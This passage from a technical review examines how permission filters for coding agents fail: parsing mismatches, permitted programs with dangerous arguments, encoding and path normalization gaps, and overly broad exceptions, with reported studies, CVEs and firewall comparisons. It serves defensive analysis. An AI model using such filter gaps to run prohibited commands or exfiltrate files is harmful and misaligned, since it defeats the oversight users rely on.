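which is either allow, ask or deny. *Eff*(*s*, *σ*) stands for the effects that Bash produces when it runs *s* without restrictions in state *σ*. The state consists of the project folder, the other files on the machine and the environment variables that the shell inherits. A policy Π sorts effects into permitted and prohibited ones. A command is active if *Eff*(*s*, *σ*) includes at least one prohibited effect, and the filter commits a violation if *s* is active and *d*(*s*) = allow.

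Like the check in WAFFLED, this definition excludes inputs that look alarming but do nothing. It is lenient toward filters because it never counts "ask" as a violation, even though users approve nearly everything. Li also leaves out confidentiality, so a filter commits a violation if it lets an agent create an empty file outside the project, but not if it lets the agent read a private file there.

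The main test policy is read-only. It allows 18 programs for inspecting files and the system, six `git` subcommands, and limited forms of two other programs. It prohibits making any lasting change to files or launching any other program.

Li sorts violations by where the filter's decision and the command's effect first differ. At the parsing boundary, the filter approves a command because it identifies different words, or different start and end points for commands, than Bash does. At the tool-argument boundary, the filter and Bash read the same words, but a permitted program does something prohibited because of its arguments, its variables or where its output goes. At the confinement boundary, the filter selects weaker limits when it approves the command, so the command can do something that the user's chosen sandbox would have prevented. One violation can cross several of these boundaries.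 Some cross none, such as those caused by a permissive default or by rules applied in the wrong order.

Li found 17 causes, seven of which were parsing mismatches. All eight checkers also allowed violations through tool arguments, so a correct parse did not guarantee safety.

Testing a checker separately from its product could give misleading results, so Li also had two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, operate the complete products. The prohibited effect occurred in 56 of 66 trials that had restrictions in place and covered several kinds of violation. In six of the other ten, the model didn't run any command, and the product's checks stopped the remaining four. Li explicitly asked the models for the commands, so the trials show that the violations are possible in practice but not how often they would occur in normal use.

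### How much the parser explains

One set of tests combines features of the shell's grammar in 420 ways, and 405 of the resulting commands are active under the read-only policy. The table shows how many of these each checker allowed. For ordinary commands, it shows how many of 161 read-only commands each checker held back and how many of 316 other commands each allowed although the policy didn't. Cline has no comparable figures for ordinary commands because Li had to test it under a different check.

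| Product | How it parses commands | Active syntax cases allowed (of 405) | Read-only commands held back (of 161) | Other commands wrongly allowed (of 316) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | Tokenizer with rewriting | 55.8% | 2.5% | 12 |
| Qwen Code | tree-sitter | 54.6% | 1.9% | 53 |
| Cline | Regular expressions | 44.0% | – | – |
| Gemini CLI | tree-sitter | 4.0% | 3.7% | 39 |
| OpenCode | tree-sitter | 3.7% | 2.5% | 48 |
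| Continue | Hand-written parser | 3.7% | 11.2% | 18 |
| Codex CLI | tree-sitter | 3.0% | 23.0% | 2 |
| Mistral Vibe | tree-sitter | 1.5% | 17.4% | 2 |

The type of parser seems to explain much of the spread. Six of the products build a syntax tree, and five of those allowed 4% of the cases or fewer. The two that rely on a tokenizer or regular expressions allowed about half. The exception is Qwen Code, which builds a syntax tree but allowed 54.6%. Li attributes Qwen Code's high rates on two other sets of attacks to how it combines its rules, not to its parser, and the same fault may well be responsible here.

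Eight products are too few to settle the matter, especially as they differ in much more than their parsers. The rate also counts every violation, including those in which the filter parsed the command correctly. The differences among the best five are small, since 1.5% is 6 cases and 4.0% is 16. Codex's rate drops from 3.0% to 1.5% when Li leaves out nine cases that don't fit its policy, so ranking these five makes little sense.

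The same division appears in a larger set of 2,685 active commands that Li produced by mutation. The five products with low rates allowed between 3.6% and 10.3% of them, and the other three allowed between 28.0% and 48.7%. The division is less clear for 33 attacks taken from published advisories. Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which did well on syntax, each allowed 30.3% of these. Real attacks can also use other methods, such as a permitted program's own arguments, and a better parser doesn't help against those.

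Shared parsers also have a drawback. Li found a defect in a parsing library that more than one product uses, and is withholding the details while the developers work on a fix.

The figures for ordinary commands help explain the low rates. Codex CLI and Mistral Vibe allowed the fewest syntax cases, but they also held back about a fifth of harmless read-only commands. Gemini CLI and OpenCode did almost as well on syntax and interrupted the user much less, but they wrongly allowed 39 and 48 of the other ordinary commands, compared with 2 each for Codex CLI and Mistral Vibe. A syntax tree identifies the commands in a line, but the filter still needs good rules about what those commands may do.

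A misread command is more dangerous under a denylist, which allows anything that doesn't match an entry, than under an allowlist, which the command must still match. When Li switched from the read-only policy to a denylist, Gemini CLI's rate on the mutated commands rose from 6.9% to 28.8%, and OpenCode's from 10.3% to 40.7%. Part of the increase is by design, because the denylist policy permits some effects that the read-only policy prohibits.

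### One parser to approve, another to refuse

The conflict between strict and lenient checking in network detectors also affects action filters. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) bases its design rules on building a desktop harness called Crewroom and testing ten others. Joshi argues that one parser can't serve both a filter that approves commands and one that refuses them. Approving commands requires an exact reading, because any misreading may let something through, while refusing them requires a broad reading that catches whatever might be dangerous.

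A filter that can ask a person for approval can use both a strict parser for automatic approvals and a permissive one for deny rules, and send any command that is neither approved nor denied to the person. This leads to more approval requests for odd but harmless commands, which adds to approval fatigue.

The strict parser also needs a definition of which commands are simple enough to approve. One option is to list the unsafe kinds of syntax and approve everything else. This interrupts the user less often, but it allows any construct missing from the list, which may be how Cursor's second flaw arose. The other option is to define a small grammar of permitted forms and ask the user about anything outside it. These are a denylist and an allowlist, applied to syntax instead of programs. Joshi also considers using an existing grammar library, which is accurate but has its own bugs.

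Under the resulting rule, a command may run without approval only if the strict parser interprets every character exactly as every supported shell would. Developers use different shells, so a filter that matches Bash perfectly could still break the rule on a machine that runs a different shell. Joshi tested Crewroom against the rule and found that it doesn't comply.

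## One object, many spellings: encodings, paths and normalization

Computers accept many spellings of the same character, file or web address, and a pattern written for one spelling doesn't match the others. A filter can therefore fail to recognize a word in a command, because it compares spellings while the executor acts on what they refer to. This can happen even when the two agree on where each command or form field begins and ends, so it is a different failure from a parsing mismatch.

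For example, the same web address can be written in many ways. Percent-encoding represents a character as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits, so `%68` stands for the letter h. Cloudflare's *How URL normalization works* describes a rule that blocks the page `/hello` but not `/%68ello`, although a web server normally treats the two as the same address. Adding the second spelling to the rule would hardly help, because each of the five letters can be plain or encoded, which gives at least 2⁵ = 32 spellings.

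The usual remedy is normalization, also called canonicalization, in which the filter rewrites every input into one standard form before applying its rules. A single rule for `hello` then covers all 32 spellings.

### Decode, normalize, judge, execute

The filter should first decode the input, then convert it to a standard form, check that form against its rules, and pass the same form to the executor. If it checks the input before decoding it, it compares `%68ello` with the blocked pattern `hello`, finds no match, and lets the request through to a server that decodes it.

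This mistake is common enough to have its own entry, *CWE-180*, in the public catalog of software weaknesses maintained by MITRE, a US nonprofit. The entry covers programs that validate an input before canonicalizing it, and so miss data that becomes invalid only afterward. One product in the entry searched web addresses for forbidden characters before decoding the addresses. Another ran its security check on a filename and then changed the first two letters of the extension. Both checks failed because the program then used a different text from the one it had checked.

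MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. A percent sign can be encoded as `%25`, so `%2568ello` becomes `%68ello` when decoded once and `hello` when decoded twice. The table shows what happens to this input when the filter and the server decode it once or twice.

| Rounds by filter | Rounds by server | Form judged | Form used | Rule that blocks `hello` | Rule that allows only `hello` |
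|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | `%68ello` | `%68ello` | Correct | Correct |
| 1 | 2 | `%68ello` | `hello` | Miss | False alarm |
| 2 | 1 | `hello` | `%68ello` | False alarm | Miss |
| 2 | 2 | `hello` | `hello` | Correct | Correct |

A filter has to decode its input as many times as the executor does. Decoding until nothing changes is mostly safe for a denylist, where the worst result is a false alarm, but it is dangerous for an allowlist because the filter can approve one object while the executor uses another.

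Designers often neglect the last step, which is to execute the same form that the filter checked. Cloudflare has one setting that normalizes URLs for its own rules and another, off by default, that normalizes the URLs it sends to the customer's server. With only the first setting on, the rules check `hello` while the server receives `%68ello` and decodes it itself. This is safe as long as Cloudflare and the server decode URLs the same way.

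Cheng, Lin and colleagues point out in *Evasion Techniques* (2012) that Microsoft's IIS web server accepts a backslash as a slash, while Apache doesn't. A filter that protects both has to normalize the same address differently for each, and somebody has to specify in its configuration which server handles each address.

### Where a path really leads

File paths have the same problem, and a path can also start in one folder and lead to another, because operating systems read two dots in a path as "the folder above". In MITRE's example, a program accepts a path if its text begins with the name of a safe folder, even if the path then leads out of that folder. The faulty program tests the text before resolving the path, and the repaired version resolves the path first and tests the result.

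Two flaws in a tool for AI agents show that this repair must be done carefully. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect agents to tools, and its reference software includes a server that gives an agent access to files in permitted folders. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how versions before July 2025 could expose files outside those folders. The server accepted any path that began with the same characters as a permitted folder's path, so if the permitted folder was `notes`, a neighboring folder called `notes-old` also passed. A sound check compares whole folder names. MITRE's repaired program in effect does this, because the text it looks for ends with a slash.

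The second flaw involved symbolic links, entries in a folder that redirect programs to a file or folder elsewhere. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025), a link inside a permitted folder could give access to files outside it. Such a path may contain no encoded characters or dots, and rewriting its text can't reveal where it leads. The check has to use the operating system to follow the link, and the result can become outdated if another program redirects the link before the file opens.

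Release 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) credits Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate with finding them. The fix protects only the server's own file operations, so an agent with shell access can still bypass them, as Zhong and colleagues found with other file tools.

### Decoding steps in web firewalls

Web application firewalls leave much of this normalization to the people who write their rules. AWS documents 30 transformations that its firewall can apply to a request before checking it against a rule. Some decode percent-encoding, JavaScript escapes, Base64 (which represents any data in 64 ordinary characters) and other notations, while others simplify paths or remove comments or extra spaces. The rule writer chooses the steps and their order, and each step uses some of the firewall's processing allowance.

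The length of the list is evidence that there is no universal standard form. AWS offers three transformations for operating-system commands. The general one deletes backslashes, while the Windows one preserves single backslashes because Windows paths contain them. AWS also offers two Base64 decoders, one of which ignores invalid characters. Some transformations lose information. For example, a JavaScript decoder can discard half of a two-byte character.

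Early versions of the ModSecurity firewall made more of the normalization choices for their users. LevelBlue's *ModSecurity 2 explicit normalisation options* explains why version 2 instead gave rule writers 19 separate functions. The right transformation depends on how the application uses the data, and with the wrong one "you might even be helping the attackers avoid detection". The designer of version 2 conceded that it was harder to use.

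The Core Rule Set, a free collection of rules for ModSecurity and compatible firewalls, gives each rule its own sequence of normalization steps. LevelBlue recommends starting the sequence with an instruction that clears inherited steps, because forgotten defaults easily cause mistakes.

Badly chosen steps also cause false alarms, especially in languages other than English. Accented Portuguese letters take up several bytes, and ModSecurity decoded each byte as a separate character, which made harmless text resemble an attack. LevelBlue reports that the developers therefore added a step that converts whole characters. But in *False Positive with Rule 942100 when matching text "大阪大"* (2025), a Core Rule Set user traced a false alarm on Japanese text to running a similar conversion before percent-decoding. The text passed inspection after the conversion but looked like an attack after the decoding.

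### A character set that nobody checked

A firewall can also refuse unusual encodings instead of decoding them. A character set determines which bytes stand for which characters, and attackers can use a rare one to write an attack in bytes that no signature covers. One Core Rule Set rule therefore accepts only UTF-8 and three character sets for Western European languages in multipart forms.

The design was sound, but OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876* (2026) disclosed a bug in the rule's implementation. A multipart form can declare a character set for each of its parts. The rule saved every declaration to the same variable, overwriting the previous one, and checked the variable only once at the end, so it checked only the last part's character set. The fix stores each declaration separately and checks them all.

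The rule's developers had assumed that the check would run once for each part of the form, but ModSecurity runs such a check once at the end, as its documentation mentions. The firewall had divided the form correctly, so this wasn't a parsing mismatch like those Akhavani and colleagues found.

OWASP CRS rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, although an attacker would still need a weakness in the application behind the firewall. The flaw had existed since the team introduced the rule and went unnoticed for years, even though the rule set is widely used and anyone can read it. Someone reported it on January 2, 2026, and the team published a fix four days later. The team also wrote 30 test cases that vary the position and number of bad declarations, and it searched its other rules for the same mistake but found none. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

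### Scanning a script when it is about to run

Antivirus developers ran into the limits of decoding in advance when trying to recognize malicious scripts. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes how vendors wrote signatures for known text, and attackers responded by splitting the text into pieces that the script joined when it ran. Scanners then began to imitate the joining, but this was fragile because programming languages offer many ways to build a string. Attackers moved on to Base64, which most scanners learned to decode, and then to small encryption schemes, which scanners generally couldn't undo.

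Vendors responded by writing signatures that match the disguise itself. According to Microsoft, these make up the vast majority of signatures for script-based malware. This approach fails when the disguise is so simple that legitimate scripts look the same, because a signature would then cause too many false alarms.

The Antimalware Scan Interface, which Microsoft announced in 2015, lets antivirus products scan a script's code after the script has decoded it, so they don't have to predict how the decoding will work. However many layers of obfuscation a script has, it must eventually give the interpreter plain code to run. At that point, the program hosting the interpreter can send the code to the installed antivirus product and wait for a verdict before running it.

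The later check also covers content that a command line doesn't show. When a command runs a script file in PowerShell, a Windows shell, a command-line monitor records only the file's name. The scanner receives the script itself, as *AMSI-Based Detection of Malicious PowerShell Code Using Contextual Embeddings* (2019) points out. Microsoft Office uses a related method for macros, which are small programs inside documents. It logs a macro's calls to the operating system with their actual data, and stops the macro for a scan when it attempts a high-risk call.

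The main limitation is that the host program has to cooperate. *Defensive Technology* (2024), a post on the text/plain blog by Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, explains that each host decides when to request a scan and must respect the result. Hosts skip some scans to save time, which reduces coverage. Browsers never request scans for the JavaScript on web pages, because they already run it in a tight sandbox. Attackers have also tampered with the interface, though most of their methods require them to already have partial control of the machine.

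*PowerPeeler* (2024) notes that PowerShell submits blocks of script for scanning but not every intermediate result. Microsoft lists PowerShell, VBScript and several other languages as supported by the interface, but not Python or Perl. This is a serious gap for coding agents, which often write and run short Python programs. Even with the plain code, the scanner still has to recognize that it is malicious, often using signatures that may be as incomplete as any denylist.

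### AgentTrust

Most action filters, like the older scanners, have to judge a command's text before anything runs. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents an open-source filter that first tries to undo common disguises. Its normalizer performs nine kinds of rewriting. For example, it replaces variables with the values the command itself assigns, decodes characters written as numbers, and rejoins words split by quotation marks. It fills in the output of a nested command only when that output is fixed text, and it never executes anything.

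AgentTrust's normalizer produces a set of variants of each command rather than one standard form. AgentTrust applies its 170 rules to the original command and every variant, then keeps the most severe verdict, so an additional rewriting step can reveal a danger but never hide one. This is a sensible way to handle lossy transformations, at least for rules that block. The shell still receives the original text, so a harmless-looking variant doesn't prove that the command is harmless.

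Yang tested the filter on two sets of commands and other actions with known correct verdicts. It was right on 95.0% of the 300 cases in the first set. For the 630 cases in the second, the paper reports 96.7% accuracy in one table and 95.4% in another, without explaining the difference. Accuracy on the disguised commands in the second set was about 93%.

These figures are probably too favorable. Yang built both collections and, when one of the 630 cases exposed a missing rule, added the rule and kept the case in the test. Yang acknowledges that the result doesn't measure performance on unseen commands. The size of the disguised subset is also unclear, because the text gives about 95 cases but the batch counts add up to 120.

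Comparing the filter with and without the normalizer is more informative, because both versions used the same rules. The filter should have blocked 344 of the 630 cases. It missed 6.4% of these (about 22) with the normalizer and 15.7% (about 54) without it. Overall accuracy was 95.4% with the normalizer and 90.3% without it. This difference of 32 cases matches the difference in missed attacks, which suggests that the normalizer caused few or no extra false alarms on this collection. The normalizer made no difference on the 300 cases, since few of them were disguised.

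Many disguised commands must have contained something that the rules recognized even without the normalizer. Yang attributes all of the 93% accuracy on disguised commands to the normalizer, but switching it off reduced the number of correct judgments by only 32, far fewer than that explanation would imply.

The remaining errors include four commands in the smaller collection that had several layers of encoding. The normalizer removed only the outermost layer. In the example Yang gives, the filter should have blocked the command but only issued a warning, and AgentTrust lets an action run after a warning. Yang plans to add a syntax tree and expects it to raise accuracy on disguised commands to about 99%, but a tree would show the structure of a nested command and not necessarily its output.

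A second model can catch some attacks that the rules miss. When Yang had DeepSeek-V3 review every action that the rules didn't block, the share of attacks missed in the larger collection fell from 6.4% to 0.3%, while false alarms rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. Reviews took an average of about 1.6 seconds each, compared with about two milliseconds for the rules.

### Text that has no plain form yet

No normalizer can resolve everything, because some commands depend on information that doesn't exist until they run. A command might delete a folder whose name comes from another program's output, or run instructions that it has yet to download. The filter could execute the inner part of the command to find out, but it would then be running untrusted code before deciding whether to allow it, so Yang leaves such parts unresolved. Even a plainly written command can be ambiguous. One of Yang's examples uploads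 whatever data it receives from another program, which could be a public report or a list of passwords.

In these cases, a filter that finds no forbidden pattern still can't determine whether the command is harmless. It should therefore refuse or escalate the command, and it needs a separate test for whether it has fully resolved the text. AgentTrust does this only in part. It sends the action for review if its own software fails, but by default it allows the action if its rules and risk patterns find nothing. Users can change that default to review.

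A strict policy can block legitimate scripts, which often use variables and nested commands, and the strictest products in Li's tests already held back many harmless commands. Escalating to a person doesn't always help, because the person sees the same unresolved text that the filter checked.

A refusal disrupts an agent less than it does a website visitor, whose browser can't respell a blocked request. A harness can return an error explaining that it accepts only plain text, and an agent with a legitimate purpose can usually rewrite the command to comply. If the command depends on a value from another program, the agent can run that program first, as a separate action, and then propose a second command with the value written out. This takes one extra step, but it lets the filter check both commands in full.

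## Why exceptions are written, and what they did to earlier security tools

A filter that blocks or escalates everything it can't resolve stops many harmless actions, so the people who work with it write exceptions for the actions they need. Each exception usually seems reasonable at the time, because the alarm that prompted it was false.

### Most alarms are false

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' theorem to work out how many alarms are real when attacks are rare. Let *I* mean that an action is malicious, ¬*I* that it is benign, and *A* that it sets off an alarm. The share of alarms that are real is

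*P*(*I*|*A*) = *P*(*I*) · *P*(*A*|*I*) / [*P*(*I*) · *P*(*A*|*I*) + *P*(¬*I*) · *P*(*A*|¬*I*)].

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is malicious, and the filter raises an alarm for 99% of malicious actions and 1% of benign ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are malicious and set off 99 alarms. The other 999,900 are benign and set off 9,999 alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. People who ignore the rarity of malicious actions tend to guess near 99%, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

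Axelsson's intrusion-detection example assumes 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion can flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless events if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. The detection rate matters much less, since at the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real when the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. The event counts are assumptions, but the conclusion holds wherever attacks are rare enough.

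For comparison, Anthropic measured a 0.4% false-alarm rate for agents in auto mode. At that rate, with the other figures in the first example unchanged, about 2.4% of alarms would be real.

False alarms from a fixed rule also repeat. If a project's test command matches a deny pattern, the filter raises a false alarm every time the agent runs the tests, and one exception ends them all. Axelsson expected security staff to ignore a detector whose alarms were mostly false, citing studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. An action filter is harder to ignore because it interrupts the work, so its users either approve requests without reading them or write an exception.

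The same theorem explains why an overly broad exception can go unnoticed. If 1 action in 10,000 is malicious, 99.99% of the actions allowed by a filter that never raises an alarm are benign. Someone who adds a broad exception therefore sees fewer interruptions and, nearly always, no harm.

### What an exception removes

Let *M* be the set of inputs that a filter's rules match, and *E* the set that its exceptions excuse. The filter then covers

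*C* = *M* \ *E*,

which means everything in *M* that isn't in *E*. A new exception removes every match it excuses from *C*, and the false alarm that prompted it may be only one of them.

Suppose a harness has three rules to stop an agent from reading secrets. The first blocks any file with `key` in its name, the second any file in the `config` folder, and the third any file in the `customers` folder. The `config` folder has 60 files and the `customers` folder has 125. Twenty files have `key` in their names: 10 in `config`, 5 in `customers` and 5 elsewhere. Together the rules match 60 + 125 + 5 = 190 files. One of these is `docs/keyboard.md`, a harmless help page that the agent needs, and the other 189 contain secrets. Each exception in the table would stop the false alarm.

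| What the exception excuses | Files still covered | Secret files that lose protection |
|---|---|---|
| `docs/keyboard.md`, from the first rule | 189 | 0 |
| All files, from the first rule | 185 | 4 |
| All files with `key` in their names, from every rule | 170 | 19 |

The last exception does more damage than switching off the faulty rule, because it also overrides two rules that had caused no trouble. The count of 19 includes only files that exist today, and any file that later gets `key` in its name will also be exempt. Attackers who can control the feature an exception checks can decide what belongs to *E*.

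### Rule exclusions in web firewalls

The Core Rule Set has to work in front of any website, so its rules contain no information about any particular application. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* gives the example of a blogger who puts an HTML heading in a WordPress post. At stricter settings, the heading matches a rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a website deliver a malicious script to its visitors. WordPress already controls which HTML tags a post may contain, so the alarm is false.

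Operators deal with such cases by writing rule exclusions, which can apply to the whole site or only to certain addresses. An exclusion can switch a rule off or exempt one form field or cookie from it. It can also cover a whole category of rules, such as those against attacks on SQL databases. OWASP CRS treats that as acceptable for an application that doesn't use SQL. But the application may start using a SQL database years later, and the exclusion will still be there.

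In its guide to moving from version 3 of the rules to version 4, OWASP CRS (2026) recommends making each exclusion as narrow as possible. If a text editor on one page needs to submit HTML, for example, the operator should exempt only that field at that address from the rule that fired, because removing the rule would end its protection for the entire application. When a program sends a header that the rules forbid, OWASP CRS prefers that the operator change the program's settings instead of weakening the rule.

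Franziska Bühler of the security company netnea describes a large company that had accumulated several hundred exclusions after several years with version 3. Some of them switched off entire rules or categories and silently kept traffic out of the logs. Bühler removed the broad ones and found that only a small part of them was necessary, for instance to exempt a single field or cookie from one rule.

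The migration took about seven months, from October 2025 to May 2026. Version 4 also caused many new false alarms. Texts containing "La France" or "Route des Alpes" matched a rule against system commands, because "la" and "route" are also Unix commands. Bühler often had to ask the application's owners whether a request was legitimate. The account covers a single customer, promotes netnea's migration tool, and omits the number of exclusions that remained. Still, it is direct evidence that broad exclusions can stay in place long after they are needed.

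Some exceptions come with the rules themselves. Version 3 included optional exclusion packages for popular applications, and OWASP CRS (2021) disclosed a serious flaw in the one for Drupal, a system for managing websites. Three of its exclusions switched off inspection of a request's contents for certain uploads, which they identified by address on the assumption that a request with such an address was meant for Drupal. Other applications can interpret the same address differently, so a request to one of them could pass without inspection. A second bug kept this part of the package active even on sites that hadn't enabled it, so sites that didn't use Drupal could also be exposed.

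The project removed the three exclusions, repaired the switch and released the fix 20 days after Andrew Howe of Loadbalancer.org reported the problem. The developers spent hours trying to reproduce the false alarms that had prompted the exclusions, but could not. They suspected that a rarely used Drupal module had caused them, and warned Drupal users that some false alarms might return. OWASP CRS (2026) has since moved the packages from the core rules into separate plugins, so sites no longer receive them automatically.

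### Trusted hosts in Content Security Policy

Content Security Policy lets a website restrict which scripts a visitor's browser may run on its pages. It serves mainly as a second line of defense against cross-site scripting. If an attacker inserts a script into a page, the browser should refuse to run it. In its traditional form, the policy lists the hosts from which the browser may load scripts. The browser refuses all other scripts, so each listed host is an exception.

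Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, measured how well these policies worked. The Google researchers searched about 106 billion pages in the company's index and found policies on nearly 1.7 million hosts. Many of the policies were copies from a few online shop platforms. Removing duplicates left 26,011 distinct policies. Of the 22,425 that were in force and tried to restrict scripts, 94.68% could not stop an inserted script.

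Most of the policies failed because of one very broad exception. The option `unsafe-inline` allows scripts written directly into the page, which is where an attacker would insert one. Of the policies, 87.63% used it without any safeguard. Weichselbaum and colleagues suggest that many sites needed the option because they would otherwise have had to rewrite large parts of their code.

The 2,437 policies without such a blanket exception are a better test of host lists. Of these, 51.05% also failed, and 41.65% listed at least one unsafe host. The people who wrote them had assumed that a trusted host would serve only safe scripts, but a large host serves many files, and an attacker may be able to misuse some of them on another site. These files usually pose no danger to the host itself, so its owner has little reason to change them and may not know that other sites' policies depend on them.

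Long lists failed more often than short ones. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and 94.8% of policies of that length failed. If each host had a one-in-five chance of being unsafe, only 0.8¹² ≈ 7% of 12-host lists would be entirely safe. Real lists aren't random selections, because the same popular hosts appear on many of them. Of the 15 most commonly listed hosts, 14 were unsafe, two of them only in combination with another risky option. The ten hosts that caused the most failures could defeat 68% of all policies, but repairing them would hardly have helped, because other hosts could still have defeated 66%.

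Even when a policy fails, attackers would need a way to insert a script before they could take over the site. The failure rates are probably too low, because the researchers searched automatically for only some of the known weaknesses.

Host lists also go out of date. In *Complex Security Policy?* (2020), Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. More than 13% of the sites that tried to restrict scripts listed domains that had expired, contained obvious typos or led to private network addresses. Anyone who registers an expired or mistyped domain takes over its exception.

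### From host lists to nonces

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed trusting individual scripts instead of hosts. The web server generates a new random token, called a nonce, for every response. It puts the nonce in the policy and on each script that the application itself includes, and the browser runs only scripts whose nonce matches. An attacker can insert a script from a well-known host but can't predict the nonce, so the browser won't run the script.

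Nonces cause a problem when one script loads another, because the second script usually has no nonce. Weichselbaum and colleagues therefore proposed an option called `strict-dynamic`, which extends the trust in a script to any scripts it loads and makes the browser ignore the host list. They acknowledge that this further exception can be exploited. If an attacker can influence the address from which a trusted script loads another, the nonce gives no protection, whereas a host list would have limited which hosts the attacker could use.

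They tested replacing a host list with nonces and `strict-dynamic` on Google Maps Activities, which had four million users a month. The team had introduced the host list in February 2015 and had to make five major changes to it that year. It grew to 15 long entries and still included at least one unsafe address. The switch required no rewriting, and the team hadn't needed to change the policy since. This was a favorable case, because the application's scripts already carried nonces.

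Adoption has been slow. In the 2016 study, fewer than 1% of policies used nonces to control scripts. Web Almanac's *Security*, part of a regular survey of the web, put the figure for 2025 at about 20% of policies that restrict scripts. Report URI (2026), a company that sells monitoring for such policies, found nonces in 24.7% of the 170,057 policies it collected. The first survey put `strict-dynamic` at about 10% and the second at 1.6%, perhaps because they counted different kinds of policy.

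The old blanket exception, `unsafe-inline`, is still common. According to Web Almanac, 92% of policies that restrict scripts include it. Current browsers ignore it when the policy also has a nonce, but if only about 20% of these policies have nonces, at least about 72% include `unsafe-inline` without one. A few of these may be safe because they identify permitted scripts by a cryptographic fingerprint, which also makes browsers ignore `unsafe-inline`.

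Some sites that use nonces use them incorrectly. *The Nonce-nce of Web Security* (2023) crawled 50,000 websites and found 598 that sent the same nonce in more than one response, or 26.3% of the sites with nonces. The server's own code repeated the nonce on 342 of these sites. On the other 256, the only cause was a cache that had stored a page with its nonce and sent it again. An attacker who learns a repeated nonce may be able to put it on a malicious script, so the exception is safe only if every response has a new nonce.

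Report URI's *Google chose CSP* relays figures showing that cross-site scripting fell from 30% of Google's payments for reported security flaws in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. The drop isn't all due to nonces, because Google also introduced Trusted Types, a feature that limits how a page's own code can turn text into scripts. The share could also have fallen because payments for other flaws rose. But Google also reported no cross-site scripting over three years on the services it had moved to Trusted Types, which a change in payments can't explain.

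### A trusted program in Cylance's antivirus

The antivirus product CylancePROTECT used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. According to the vendor's explanation in Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, a parser extracted features, which can be any measurable aspects of a file, and an algorithm then used them to calculate a score.

On July 18, 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber announced that it could make Cylance's antivirus product accept known malware. The product seemed to give special treatment to files from a certain video game, according to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) explains that the model included an allowlisting function and relied too heavily on specific details of a file. The function was presumably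 meant to prevent false alarms about legitimate programs.

This exception changed a file's score instead of switching a rule off, as a firewall exclusion does. Features associated with the trusted program counted in a file's favor and could outweigh evidence that it was malware. The design would have been safe only if malware never had those features.

Skylight reported success with more than 83% of 384 malicious files, while Cylance measured a 50% success rate in internal tests. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) objected to the term "universal bypass" because the flaw affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. CERT/CC considered the difference unimportant because an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

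Three days after the announcement, the vendor had repaired the scoring on its own servers and promised an update for customers' computers within days. To repair the scoring, it added controls to the parser to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

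Cylance told CERT/CC it had fully fixed the flaw. CERT/CC expected the repair to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder, but believed that the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for manipulation, so it advised customers to add other layers of detection. Its doubts came mainly from research on image recognition, and it knew of no public evidence on whether program files are equally easy to manipulate. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports Ashkenazy of Skylight as saying that a full solution would probably involve retraining the model and removing its lists of trusted and forbidden items, or at least giving them less weight. The vendor's changes go partway toward this, but none of these accounts includes an independent test of the repaired product.

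### What happens without exceptions

Despite failures like these, forbidding exceptions altogether could leave a system less protected. OWASP CRS warns that false alarms which block legitimate users create pressure to disable the rules or remove the firewall. Even a filter with clumsy exceptions is better than one that is off. False alarms also do harm while the filter stays on, because they hide real attacks in the logs and can expose private data. For example, if a user's password happens to resemble a system path, the firewall may write it to the log in plain text at every login.

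The warning about disabled firewalls is based on experience rather than measurement, but Roth and colleagues measured a similar problem. Of 449 sites that ran a content-restriction policy in test mode, 251 (56%) never enforced one. Others updated their host lists for months and then gave up. The archived policies don't show why each site stopped, but many operators told the same researchers in a survey that they had found the system too complex. Many Claude Code sessions also run without permission prompts, though some of those users may never have tried to write exceptions.

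This is an argument for exceptions, but not for broad ones. In the example with `docs/keyboard.md`, the narrowest exception stops the false alarm as well as the others do and leaves all 189 secret files protected. But it takes more work to write because its author has to find out which rule fired, which part of the input triggered it, and whether the application needs that input. At netnea's customer, tuning the rules in parallel with the old ones took 44% of the effort, including some repairs to the analysis software, and Bühler could consult the application's developers. A developer in a coding session wants to get past a prompt in a few seconds, which may be why so many allow rules for Claude Code are very broad.

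## How exceptions fail in agent filters

Companies that make coding agents write exceptions for much the same reasons as their users do. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic added a check to Claude Code that asked for approval before a web or shell tool sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, it limited the check to one kind of shell command so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop for a prompt.

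An agent's filter has built-in exceptions as well as the allow rules that users add. Either kind can match more commands than its author intended, or permit a program that does more than its name suggests. Some commands get past the filter only because nobody thought to list them, and some exceptions turn off a separate protection along with the approval prompt.

### Entries that cover too much

Claude Code has a list of commands that Anthropic has classed as safe, which it runs without asking the user. Before version 1.0.4, this list was too broad, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*. An agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without prompting the user at either step. GitHub, which registered the flaw, rated its severity 7.1 out of 10.

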